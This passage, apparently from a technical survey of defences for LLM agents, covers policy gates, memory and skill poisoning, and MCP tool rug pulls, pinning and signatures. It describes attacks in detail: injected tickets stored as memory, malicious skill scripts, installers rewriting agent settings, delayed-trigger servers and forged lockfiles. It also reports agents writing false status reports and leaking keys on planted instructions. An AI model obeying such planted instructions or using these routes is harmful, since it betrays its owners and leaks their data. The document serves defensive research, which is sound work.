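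On the shop's adversarial tasks, Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed all the rules in 23.5% of cases and carried out the customer's harmful goal in 29.4%. With Agent-C, the figures were 100% and 0%. The theorem predicts this result if the developers have written the rules correctly, so the effect on ordinary work is more informative. Agent-C raised the share of the shop's ordinary tasks completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5% with Sonnet 4.5, and from 71.0% to 73.6% with GPT-5. However, the checks take time, and with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, ordinary tasks took 44% longer on average than without restrictions.

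### Calls that carry a proof

A gate has to decide by itself whether to accept a call, so it can only enforce rules that a program can evaluate on the spot. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the difficult part of this work to the agent:

1. People write a contract in a formal language. It contains the conditions that must always hold, the available tools, and a model of each tool that describes every state a call could lead to.
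2. The agent proposes a call and attaches a mathematical proof that the call is safe.
3. A program called the Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, and a small checker tests the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise the agent receives an error message and can try again.

The agent must prove that, in every state that satisfies the contract and matches what the agent can see, the tool's model allows at least one outcome and every outcome it allows satisfies the contract. Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, since there would be no outcome to check. The statement must also allow for changes that may occur while the agent prepares its proof.

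For a first refund of $40 on a $40 order, the proof would be simple arithmetic. For a second refund on that order, the statement is false, so no correct proof exists. The contract can also set a total budget without limiting each payment, which lets the agent divide the money in any way.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the contract's conditions hold at every moment the contract is active, for every possible agent and every sequence of requests. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the conditions, and any operation that starts in such a state passes only through states that also satisfy them. The proof depends on a correct checker, tool models that include everything the tools can do, and an Airlock that runs as designed and keeps the conditions true between calls.

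Under these assumptions, the conditions hold in the Airlock's records. Protecting the outside world also requires those records to be accurate. For instance, a payment may appear to be within budget because the record omits a fee that the service charged. The conditions must also express what people want to protect. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good contract takes substantial work and that enforcement cannot repair a bad one.

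The result holds for any agent that is isolated, meaning that it can affect the world only through the Airlock. If an agent could also delete emails directly while one of its tools was reading the mailbox, the tool's model would have to include anything the agent might do in the meantime. If that included breaking the contract, the Airlock could never approve a call. The usual way to isolate an agent is to run it in a sandbox with no network connection, except perhaps to the model's provider, and no access to the Airlock's credentials. An agent can keep some direct access if the tool models cover everything it could do with that access and none of it breaks the contract or makes the records inaccurate.

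In one of the paper's examples, an agent is arranging a trip and reads an email telling it to send the client's passport to an unknown address. The Airlock rejects the call because the contract allows only the consulate to receive the passport, so it doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. Checking each call can block forbidden actions, but it can't make the agent finish arranging the trip. If the agent doesn't cooperate, the Airlock can still end the contract at a deadline and begin a refund.

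### Tests with a compromised model

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how well different checks work when the model does not resist. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 simulated tools, including a shell and a tool that sends data to web addresses, and compared four versions of a policy gate. The simplest had only a list of permitted tools. Two others also checked arguments, one naively and one with protection against tricks such as writing a forbidden value in an unusual form. The strictest limited each call to what the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

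The researchers first counted how many of 33 working attack variants each gate would accept. They then ran the tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attacks for each combination of gate and model:

| Gate | Attack variants accepted, out of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | All | 66% | 86% |
| List of tools only | 27 | 42% | 67% |
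| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Limits for each task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

The naive and hardened argument checks did about equally well with the real models, which did not try to disguise their arguments. A simulated attacker that did disguise them, given up to 25 attempts, succeeded 85% of the time against the naive checks and 31% against the hardened ones. Developers who test only with simple attacks could therefore miss a serious weakness.

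In another simulation, the model obeyed every injected instruction and tried every attack. When restricted only by a list of tools, it took at least one unauthorised action in 92% of runs and a severe one in 62%. Limits for each task reduced these figures to 23% and 0%. The 7B model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without the strictest gate, while the 1.5B model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with it, because the gate also blocked many of the model's own mistakes.

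These results probably overstate how well the strictest gate works. Its limits matched the definition of an authorised action that Aljumaily and colleagues used to score the runs, so it was bound to do well. In practice, developers forget rules. When the researchers removed each rule with a probability of 20%, the average harm from a fully compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale. They also tested only small models and fixed attacks. It is more certain that a bare list of tools is weak, since it does not check arguments at all.

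Fourteen attacks on the real models got past the strictest gate, all on the same task. The agent had permission to write a status report, and the injected text led it to write a false one. The tool and the destination were correct, so stricter checks on the call's form would not have stopped these attacks.

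## Agents that can rewrite their own instructions, memory and skills

Many current agents have files that the harness loads at the start of every session. These files hold notes about the user, standing instructions, and skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes code for particular jobs. The agent can often edit these files itself, so its instructions may no longer be what the developers wrote. A false status report misleads the people who read it, but if the agent writes the same falsehood into one of these files, it also misleads the agent from then on.

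Suppose the shop gives its support agent a notes file so that staff don't have to explain things twice. One malicious ticket could then affect later sessions:

1. The agent reads a ticket with an injected instruction that resembles a shop policy.
2. The agent saves the supposed policy in its notes.
3. The session ends, and the ticket is no longer in the model's input.
4. The next day, the agent handles another customer's ticket. The harness loads the notes, and the model treats the instruction as the shop's own.

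The poisoned note cannot add a tool or raise the refund limit, because it does not change the registry or the policy gate. However, it weakens limits that developers set for each session. Suppose the agent can reach only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. An ordinary injection then puts only the attacker's own orders at risk, but a poisoned note takes effect in other customers' sessions, where the agent can reach their orders.

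### How often a stored injection works later

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into 155 series, with each task in a new session. They added an injected instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. Later sessions could receive the instruction only through memory. The researchers tested five open-source memory systems, which automatically save material from each session. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 series that stay within one setting, such as banking:

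| Memory system | Runs that stored at least part of the injection | Runs with a later successful attack | The same, with optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 15% | 40% |

For the last column, a second model refined the injected text for each memory system. Most systems stored the injection almost every time, but they differed in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM returned some of the injected material in 90% of later sessions, and Graphiti in 33%.

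A test that ends with the first session can miss such attacks. With Graphiti and optimised text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal immediately in only 4% of runs, but did so in at least one later session in 30%. The second figure is higher partly because most series have several later sessions. The injection can also spread, because the memory system may save a record when the agent acts on a stored instruction. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough. A long harmless history makes attacks less effective. In series that mixed all four settings and began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, attacks succeeded in later sessions in none of the runs with Letta, but in 45% of those with Memora.

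In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

Coding agents that decide what to write in their instruction files seem harder to poison from outside. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, could not reliably get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite these files by showing the agents external text. They therefore planted instructions in the files directly, as could happen when a user copies a configuration from an online forum. An instruction to expose a private key worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% of runs and never on Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 followed a less suspicious instruction, to install an outdated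 package with known vulnerabilities, in 90% of runs. They ran each test ten times, so these percentages are rough.

When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the private-key test over several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused the planted instruction every time but never removed it from the file, so a later session with a weaker model would load it again. Haiku 4.5 complied in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second ones. The researchers think Haiku treated the instruction as less suspicious the second time because the code it had written the first time already contained the harmful lines.

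### Files that a freeze must cover

Developers can close this route by preventing the agent from changing anything that later sessions load. They first have to find all of it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, has an unusually large number of such files. OpenClaw's documentation lists eight that the harness loads at the start of a session, and the agent also has a folder of skills:

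| Content | Files |
|---|---|
| Operating instructions | `AGENTS.md` |
| Persona, name and owner's profile | `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md` |
| Notes on tools, and instructions for particular occasions such as the first run | `TOOLS.md`, `HEARTBEAT.md`, `BOOTSTRAP.md` |
| Long-term memory | `MEMORY.md` |
| Skills | `skills/`, with descriptions and scripts |

An automatically loaded file can contain instructions for the agent to read other files. Instructions that Gadgil and colleagues planted in those other files also worked, so a freeze has to include those files too.

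Settings outside the agent's folder matter as well. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco demonstrated an attack in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory files during installation. The package also changed a setting that runs a command before every prompt, and edited a start-up file so that it turned memory loading back on if the user had disabled it. Freezing only the memory files would not have prevented the other two changes.

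The package's installation script made these changes, so the lock has to cover every program the agent can start, for example through file permissions. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. According to Habler and Chang, the company considers the machine's user fully trusted and deliberately lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories.

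A freeze also preserves anything harmful that is already in the files, so somebody has to review them first.

### Poisoning a live OpenClaw agent

In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker changes OpenClaw's files. They ran the agent on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved, and the researchers controlled every address that received email.

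The study used 12 harm scenarios. Six involved leaks of private data: login credentials, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails and a medical file. The other six involved actions that are hard to undo: refunding all recent charges, canceling subscriptions, deleting emails, deleting the agent's own workspace, and sending a false email that ended a contract or gave an outsider access to the owner's cloud account.

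Most attacks had two phases. First, a message led the agent to change its memory or identity files, or the researchers installed a malicious skill. Then an innocent-sounding request in a new session triggered the harm. For example, OpenClaw normally asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds. With a false record in its memory that the owner regularly issued such refunds, it issued them without asking.

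An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Each model faced 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs:

| Model | No poisoning | Skills | Identity files | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
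| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Even for Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, each kind of poisoning more than tripled the success rate. Half of the memory cases planted false context within a single conversation and changed no file. The cases that used the memory file were more dangerous than the table's memory column indicates, because once the false entry was in the file, the harmful action followed 80–100% of the time, depending on the model.

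The test software also sent its messages through Telegram, which owners use to give OpenClaw orders, so the results indicate how the agent treats messages that seem to come from its owner. An attacker who can only hide text in a web page might find it harder to change the files, as Gadgil and colleagues found with coding agents.

The researchers also tested written safety advice with Sonnet 4.5. When `AGENTS.md` contained general principles, such as taking extra care with irreversible actions, attacks still succeeded 59.9% of the time on average across the three kinds of poisoning. A skill with a checklist to follow before risky actions worked better. It reduced the attack success rate to 17.5% for poisoned memory and 9.2% for poisoned identity files, but only to 63.8% for malicious skills. The user also had to load the checklist at the start of each session. When it was installed but not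 loaded, the agent did not consult it, and attacks through memory succeeded 71.7% of the time.

### An instruction not to write, compared with a write lock

Wang, Tu and colleagues also tested what they call file protection. They measured how often the agent changed its memory and identity files in response to malicious requests, and to legitimate ones such as recording a refund policy:

| Model | Malicious changes, before → after protection | Legitimate changes, before → after protection |
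|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |

The average rate of malicious changes fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The paper concludes that protection effectively stops the agent from learning, because current models cannot reliably tell malicious updates from legitimate ones.

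The protection was only a passage in `AGENTS.md` telling the model to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and to wait for approval before writing. The files remained writable, and Sonnet 4.5 still made about one in six of the malicious changes. The test therefore measures how well models follow an instruction, not how secure the agent would be if it could not write to the files.

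The fall in legitimate changes is also hard to interpret. The instruction applied to both harmless and harmful updates, so a model that obeyed it would hold back both. Since the researchers counted changes to files, a useful update waiting for the owner's approval would count as blocked. If the owner answered promptly, many more useful updates might go through.

A write lock works regardless of how the model behaves. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* describes a sandbox setting, `ro`, that makes the agent's workspace read-only and disables the tools for writing and editing files. A complete lock blocks legitimate changes by the agent as well as malicious ones, so someone else has to make the updates.

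### Skills that contain code

File protection in the OpenClaw study did not cover skills. A skill has a text description, which the model reads, and may have scripts, which run directly on the computer. In one case, a skill for looking up internet addresses had a harmless description and returned the correct answer while its script deleted the agent's workspace in the background.

Models that resist suspicious text may still run harmful code. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3.3% of cases when the malicious part was in a skill's description and in 100% when it was in a script. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 35.0% and 77.1%. Its rate for scripts was below 100% because it sometimes read a script first and refused to run it.

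A poisoned note can influence only which permitted calls the model proposes, but a malicious script can also bypass the policy gate. Wang, Tu and colleagues recommend signing code, sandboxing scripts, or requiring human approval before a script runs. Developers can also use lockfiles, which record the exact versions that reviewers approved.

Reviewing skills is important. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills contained at least one vulnerability.

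Some agents write their own skills after completing a task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. If an injection adds a harmful step to the task, the agent includes that step in the new skill, and nothing inspects the skill before the agent saves it. Each time the skill runs without an error, the agent treats every step in it as validated. It then bases later versions of the skill on those steps, so the harmful step becomes harder to remove.

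### The case for learning and the case for freezing

An agent that remembers corrections doesn't need to be given them again. In Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents with memory, at 27% lower cost, and the document-checking company Wisedocs reports 30% faster verification. These are customers' figures in marketing material that doesn't explain how they were measured.

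In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let 90 agents build a shared knowledge base from simulated telecoms support tasks, then gave it to new agents. On tasks the first group had not seen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.80. GLM-5 scored 0.96 without the knowledge base and gained almost nothing from it, so the benefit depends on how much the agent still has to learn.

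Freezing an agent's files lets reviewers know exactly which instructions it will load. If the agent edits those files, an old review no longer describes the current agent. Memory can also change which tools the agent chooses, even without an attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes itself new rules after observing harmful behaviour. An attacker can provoke such behaviour so that the defence learns a rule that stops the attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

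Developers can still improve a frozen agent between builds by studying its mistakes, writing down the lessons and reviewing them before the next release. This suits the shop's support agent, whose work changes slowly, better than a personal assistant, whose owner expects it to remember a new phone number immediately. The kind of information also matters, because a phone number is a fact about one person, while a new refund rule changes how the agent behaves towards everyone.

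### Approved writes and separate stores

Developers can let the agent propose changes that take effect only after a person approves them. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for important files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. To enforce this, the harness could save proposals separately and give only the owner permission to change the live files. The agent could then keep learning, but only as fast as the reviewer approves its changes.

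The method depends on the reviewer noticing a bad change. Some false entries are easy to check, such as a refund habit, which the owner can compare with the payment history before the agent records it. Wang, Tu and colleagues point out that false claims about whom the owner trusts are harder to verify, since no external record shows what the owner prefers. Frequent requests may also lead people to approve changes without reading them, as with approval prompts for tool calls.

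Another approach separates information by how much authority it needs. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that less trusted files should supply facts but never override safety rules. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a product that lets developers attach up to eight memory stores to a session. Each can be read-only or writable, and the file system enforces the choice. Stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns that a successful injection could write malicious content that agents in later sessions would trust.

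The shop could put its refund policy in a read-only store and keep a writable store for each customer. A malicious ticket could then poison only the notes about the customer who sent it. This works only if the harness chooses the store from the shop's own records, because an attacker could otherwise claim to be someone else. Anthropic's product also keeps every earlier version of a memory, so developers can undo a bad change once they notice it.

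### Memory with proved integrity

PerMIT, the memory system that Jiang and colleagues built, lets an agent save outside information but restricts how the information can affect it later. The harness labels everything in memory by its source. It trusts only what the user typed and what the user, or a model acting as verifier, has confirmed. The system works as follows:

1. The harness stores web pages, tool results and other outside content as untrusted.
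2. One model plans and proposes tool calls. It cannot read untrusted content and receives only a handle, a reference that doesn't reveal the text.
3. A second model can search the untrusted content but has no tools.
4. If the planning model wants to use an untrusted value in a call, a gate displays the exact value, its source and the tool that would receive it.
5. If the user accepts, the harness makes a trusted copy and runs the call. Otherwise, the value goes nowhere.

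Suppose an old ticket asks the shop to send future replies to a different email address. The support agent could find the address in memory, but `send_reply` could use it only after a staff member had seen and accepted it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this system. Under the first, Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that sends money, is either a value the user typed or one the user accepted for that tool. This holds regardless of how the planning model behaves.

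The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things and the system makes the same random choices, but the untrusted content differs. Let D be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and let B be the planning model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

*If D(run 1) = D(run 2), then B(run 1) = B(run 2).*

Hidden text in memory can therefore affect the planning model only by changing what the gate displays or what the user decides. An attacker could still deceive the user, but each attempt leaves a record that others can inspect.

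Both theorems are proved in Lean for a system with one user and for runs of any length. Some extensions have only written proofs, including the full treatment of calls that handle several values at once and a version in which many users share a memory. The Lean proofs apply to a mathematical model of the system and do not establish that a deployed harness matches it. The theorems also do not cover a compromised harness or information that leaks through timing.

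The gate confirms individual values for a tool, not the whole transaction. Suppose a staff member accepts a €40 refund for one order and a €90 refund for another. Both order numbers and both amounts are now acceptable for `issue_refund`, so the agent could later refund €90 on the €40 order without asking again. The shop would still need the rule that a refund cannot exceed the order's price. A confirmed value can also be false, because the theorems only concern whether the agent is permitted to use it.

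Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an injection lies dormant in memory until a later session. With one common type of memory and no defence, 0–80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With PerMIT and a language model deciding at the gate, none succeeded on any of the four main models. Even with a gate that accepted everything, at most 10% succeeded. The agents kept most of their useful memory abilities, with average scores of 71–93%, compared with 89–97% when the gate always decided correctly. The researchers have not yet tested attackers who adapt their text to deceive a particular verifier.

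In the shared version, once enough users have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users can use it with that tool without confirming it again. This saves work, but if several people mistakenly confirm a poisoned entry, it could become available to everyone. Under one set of assumptions about how often reviewers detect poisoned entries, the researchers calculate that each attempt to promote one has at most a 0.9% chance of succeeding. In their telecoms experiment, they submitted 12 entries containing direct injections, and none gained enough confirmations.

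## Tools that change after the build

A write lock on an agent's own files does not cover tools that another company supplies. Suppose the shop gets `issue_refund` from its payment company and `look_up_order` from the company that hosts its order database. Either company can change its tool without touching a file on the shop's machines. The registry would still contain the same four names, but one would now refer to a different tool.

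### How agents load tools from outside servers

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting such tools, in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates the protocol's latest version to 28 July 2026.

The program that offers the tools is the server. It may run on the shop's own machine, as an installed package, or on the provider's computers. On the agent's side, a client inside the harness manages the connection to each server. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, describe how the two work together:

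1. The client asks the server for its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's definition, meaning its name, description and argument schema.
3. When the model proposes a call, the client sends it to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result.

The client receives whatever definition the server returns at that moment. Bhatt and colleagues point out that standard definitions contain nothing that lets a client verify who wrote them or whether they have changed. In step 3, the client sees the result but not the code that produced it. A frozen list of tool names therefore limits which names the agent can call, but the provider can still change what the tools do.

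### Three kinds of change

Developers can detect some changes with a hash, a short value that a program computes from a text or file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash.

| What changes | Example for `issue_refund` | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The payment company rewrites the description | A hash of the definition |
| Code on the shop's machine | An update replaces the package that runs the server | A hash of the package and of everything it depends on |
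| A remote service | The payment company changes its own software | Only the service's answers |

The model reads the tool's definition at every step, so a new description can change which calls it proposes. A hostile description works like a prompt injection, except that it affects every session and the attacker doesn't have to send a ticket.

A change in code or in a remote service can undermine the policy gate even without an attacker. Suppose `issue_refund` takes the amount in cents, so the gate's limit of €100 is set as 10,000. The payment company's service then starts treating the amount as whole euros. A proposed refund of 4,000, meant as €40, still passes the gate because it is under 10,000, but it now pays out €4,000.

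Skills that an agent installs can change in the same ways, and so can a model that a provider hosts.

### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. Either the provider or someone who has taken over its server may make the change. Bhatt and colleagues explain that clients typically approve a tool once and do not check its full definition again before later calls. If the tool's name stays the same, the user may never see another approval request.

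*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes two real cases from 2025. The package `postmark-mcp` had fifteen clean versions before an update made it send the messages it processed to an unauthorised destination. In the other case, a vulnerability listed as CVE-2025-54136, agents built into code editors kept trusting a tool configuration that the user had approved, even after someone had changed the program it started.

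A server can also contain the harmful behaviour from the start and activate it later. In the model Rostamzadeh and colleagues use, the server returns unaltered results for every call before the Nth and altered results from then on. Reviewers who make fewer than N test calls see only unaltered results. The code is never updated, so its hash stays the same.

The researchers built such servers for four kinds of work, including financial analysis and browser control. Their attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A monitor that learned the pattern of each server's benign responses and checked for deviations reduced this to 42.7%, so most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still succeeded.

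### Pinning a definition

To pin a tool is to accept only the version that someone has reviewed. For a definition, this works as follows:

1. The harness fetches the definition from the server, and a developer reviews it.
2. A program rewrites the definition in a standard form, for instance with its fields in alphabetical order and without optional spaces.
3. The program computes a hash of the result, usually with a method called SHA-256.
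4. It records the hash in a lockfile, which the developers store with the agent's code.
5. Each time the harness loads the tool, it fetches the definition again and repeats steps 2 and 3.
6. If the new hash equals the recorded one, the harness loads the tool. Otherwise it refuses the tool or asks a person to approve the new definition.

When the server returns a tool's definition, the harness converts it to standard form and hashes it. The harness loads the tool only if this hash matches the tool's hash in the lockfile.

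The standard form prevents false alarms, because two programs can write the same definition with different spacing. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a security scanner that removed surrounding spaces before it hashed a description. A later check hashed the raw text and wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as changed.

mcpseal, a small open-source program, does the comparison outside the agent's harness. It relays the messages between client and server, and blocks a changed definition before the client receives it. Its hash covers the name, the description and the argument schema. A change to any other field, such as the optional hints about a tool's behaviour, would therefore pass. Another program, MCPShield, keeps a lockfile of hashes for server configurations, but Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*,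 notes that it does not analyse what a server does.

A proposal called SEP-1766 would require every MCP server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each of its tools. It was not yet part of the protocol on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). Published hashes would make changes easier to notice, but the harness would still need its own record, because a server that changes a tool can also publish a new hash.

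Some servers change their tools while an agent is running, for good reasons. A post in *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a server that offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools afterwards. Another server checks the type of software project that is open and then adds suitable tools. A harness that accepts only the initial list would break both. Developers can avoid this by reviewing and pinning every tool the server might offer, and letting the harness load whichever of them appear.

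The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, and a server's tool list no longer varies between connections, according to the revision's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Reviewers and agents should therefore see the same list, at least until the provider updates it.

### What signatures add

A matching hash shows that a definition is the one the developers reviewed, but not who wrote it. This matters at the first approval, because the definition may come from an impostor who copied a well-known tool's name and description.

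ETDI, the extension to MCP that Bhatt and colleagues propose, adds digital signatures. The provider signs each definition with a private key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. Under ETDI's rules, any change to the tool requires a new version number and a new signature. The client then acts on what it finds:

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
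| A tool it has not seen before | Asks the user for approval |
| A newer version | Asks for approval again |
| The approved version number with different content | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on the client's policy |

The signed definition can also include a hash of the service's interface contract, which lists the requests the service accepts and the responses it returns. If the payment company changed the contract so that amounts are in euros, the hash would change and the shop would have to approve the new version.

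The scheme depends on the provider keeping its private key secret, since anyone who steals the key can sign a false definition. It also depends on the provider's honesty. A provider carrying out a rug pull can sign the harmful version, and the user then has to recognise the danger in an approval prompt. If the provider changes only its software and leaves the definition and contract as they were, the old signature remains valid and no prompt appears. ETDI forbids such changes, but the client cannot detect them.

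Signing the code itself has a similar limit. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a signature proves who published the exact bytes but not what the code does when it runs. The paper proposes restricting which data each run of a tool receives, so the shop would not have to judge the code.

### Who can forge a lockfile

An attacker who can edit the lockfile can replace the recorded hash with the hash of a harmful tool. The comparison then succeeds.

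*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes software that tries to detect such edits. It checks the hash of every agent file it installs and stops if one does not match. It also adds a code to the lockfile, computed from the lockfile's contents and a secret key. By default, the software derives this key from the lockfile's location on the machine. Any program running under the same user account can read the key, edit the lockfile and produce a valid code.

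The stamp therefore detects accidents, such as a badly merged file, but not an attacker who controls a program on that account. An agent with a shell could become such a program if an injection misleads it. Madatha suggests a signing key that belongs to the organisation, but the software does not support one yet. The shop could also keep the lockfile and run the comparison under an account that the agent cannot use.

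### How often published servers change

The public MCP registry lists servers that anyone can install. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 of them in August 2026, along with their 72,606 version records. Of the servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Comparing consecutive versions gave 37,160 version changes to examine.

Between versions, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers changed their description, their packages or their network addresses. The table gives the share of servers with each kind of change, and one server can appear in several rows:

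| Kind of change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description changed | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Instructions for running the package changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method changed | 84 | 0.9% |
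| Package moved to another package registry | 13 | 0.1% |

Kraishan classifies 40.6% of the servers as having changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. This figure counts every rewritten description, including a corrected typing error, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The 370 servers that moved to another host are more concerning. An agent already using one of them would start sending its data to a different machine, and the protocol would not notify anyone. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

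A scan of the source code of 14,353 servers found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning, but many of the scanner's warnings were false. Kraishan suggests careless maintenance may explain both the changes and the weaknesses.

The census excludes servers that published only one version, so it overstates how often a typical server changes. Bharti followed the whole registry for 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of changes. If the shop used ten typical servers, it could expect about one changed entry a month.

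In Bharti's simulation, a team that rechecked only the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Comparing hashes catches every such change and, across the registry, would produce about 39 alerts a day, or two for every thousand servers.

Neither study shows how often providers rewrite the tool definitions that the model reads. The registry's description is a short text about the whole server, and none of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. A provider can therefore change a definition without leaving any trace in the registry.

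### Different answers from the same version

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, looked for changes that a version number does not reveal. They sent fixed requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers, and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The recorded server versions never changed, but seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data, as they should.
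- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation drifted gradually. After 55 days, its answers had the maximum possible distance from the original ones.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled the servers. The servers had fixed version numbers, but they relied on another package for which several versions were acceptable.

The researchers found no evidence of malice. The last group shows why a lockfile has to include every package a server depends on. No lockfile on the user's side would have prevented the documentation tool from changing, because the change came from the remote service.

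ProbeID detects such changes by testing the tool. At approval, it records the tool's answers to as many as 512 test requests, and removes details that always vary, such as timestamps. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID sends the requests again and scores each new answer from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). It accepts the tool if the average score is at most

*s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)*

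where s is the tool's normal variation, m is the number of requests, and δ is the accepted risk of refusing an unchanged tool. With δ at 5% and a tool that normally gives identical answers, the limit is 0.06 for 512 requests. For seven requests it is 0.51, so a tool could answer three of the seven completely differently and still pass.

Chen and colleagues tested this gate with an agent on 16 tasks. In the attacked runs, they replaced four servers with altered ones under the same names. They then repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to find out which answers had been wrong:

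| Run | Calls they could check | Wrong answers the agent received | Tasks with a wrong answer | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original servers, no gate | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Original servers, gate | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered servers, no gate | 1,476 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered servers, gate | 1,159 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The gate did not reduce the number of completed tasks. However, the benchmark counted every task as a success in all four runs, even when the agent had used wrong values, so the completion count could not show the harm. The gate's drawbacks were the 102 refused calls and about 500 test requests for each check. Developers also have to record a new set of answers whenever a legitimate update changes what a tool returns.

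A smaller version, which made 32 requests and counted any difference as a full mismatch, did about as well in a single run. It let through 22 wrong answers and made about 8,400 test requests instead of 126,000. This strict comparison is less suitable for tools whose answers naturally vary.

All 20 wrong answers that passed the full gate came from two tools. One performs calculations on data that the user has stored, and the test requests referred to data that did not exist. For the other, ProbeID could generate only seven different requests, none of which triggered the altered behaviour. Rare changes are also hard to detect. In a separate test, a change that affected one request in twenty passed on 14 of 22 tools even with all 512 requests.

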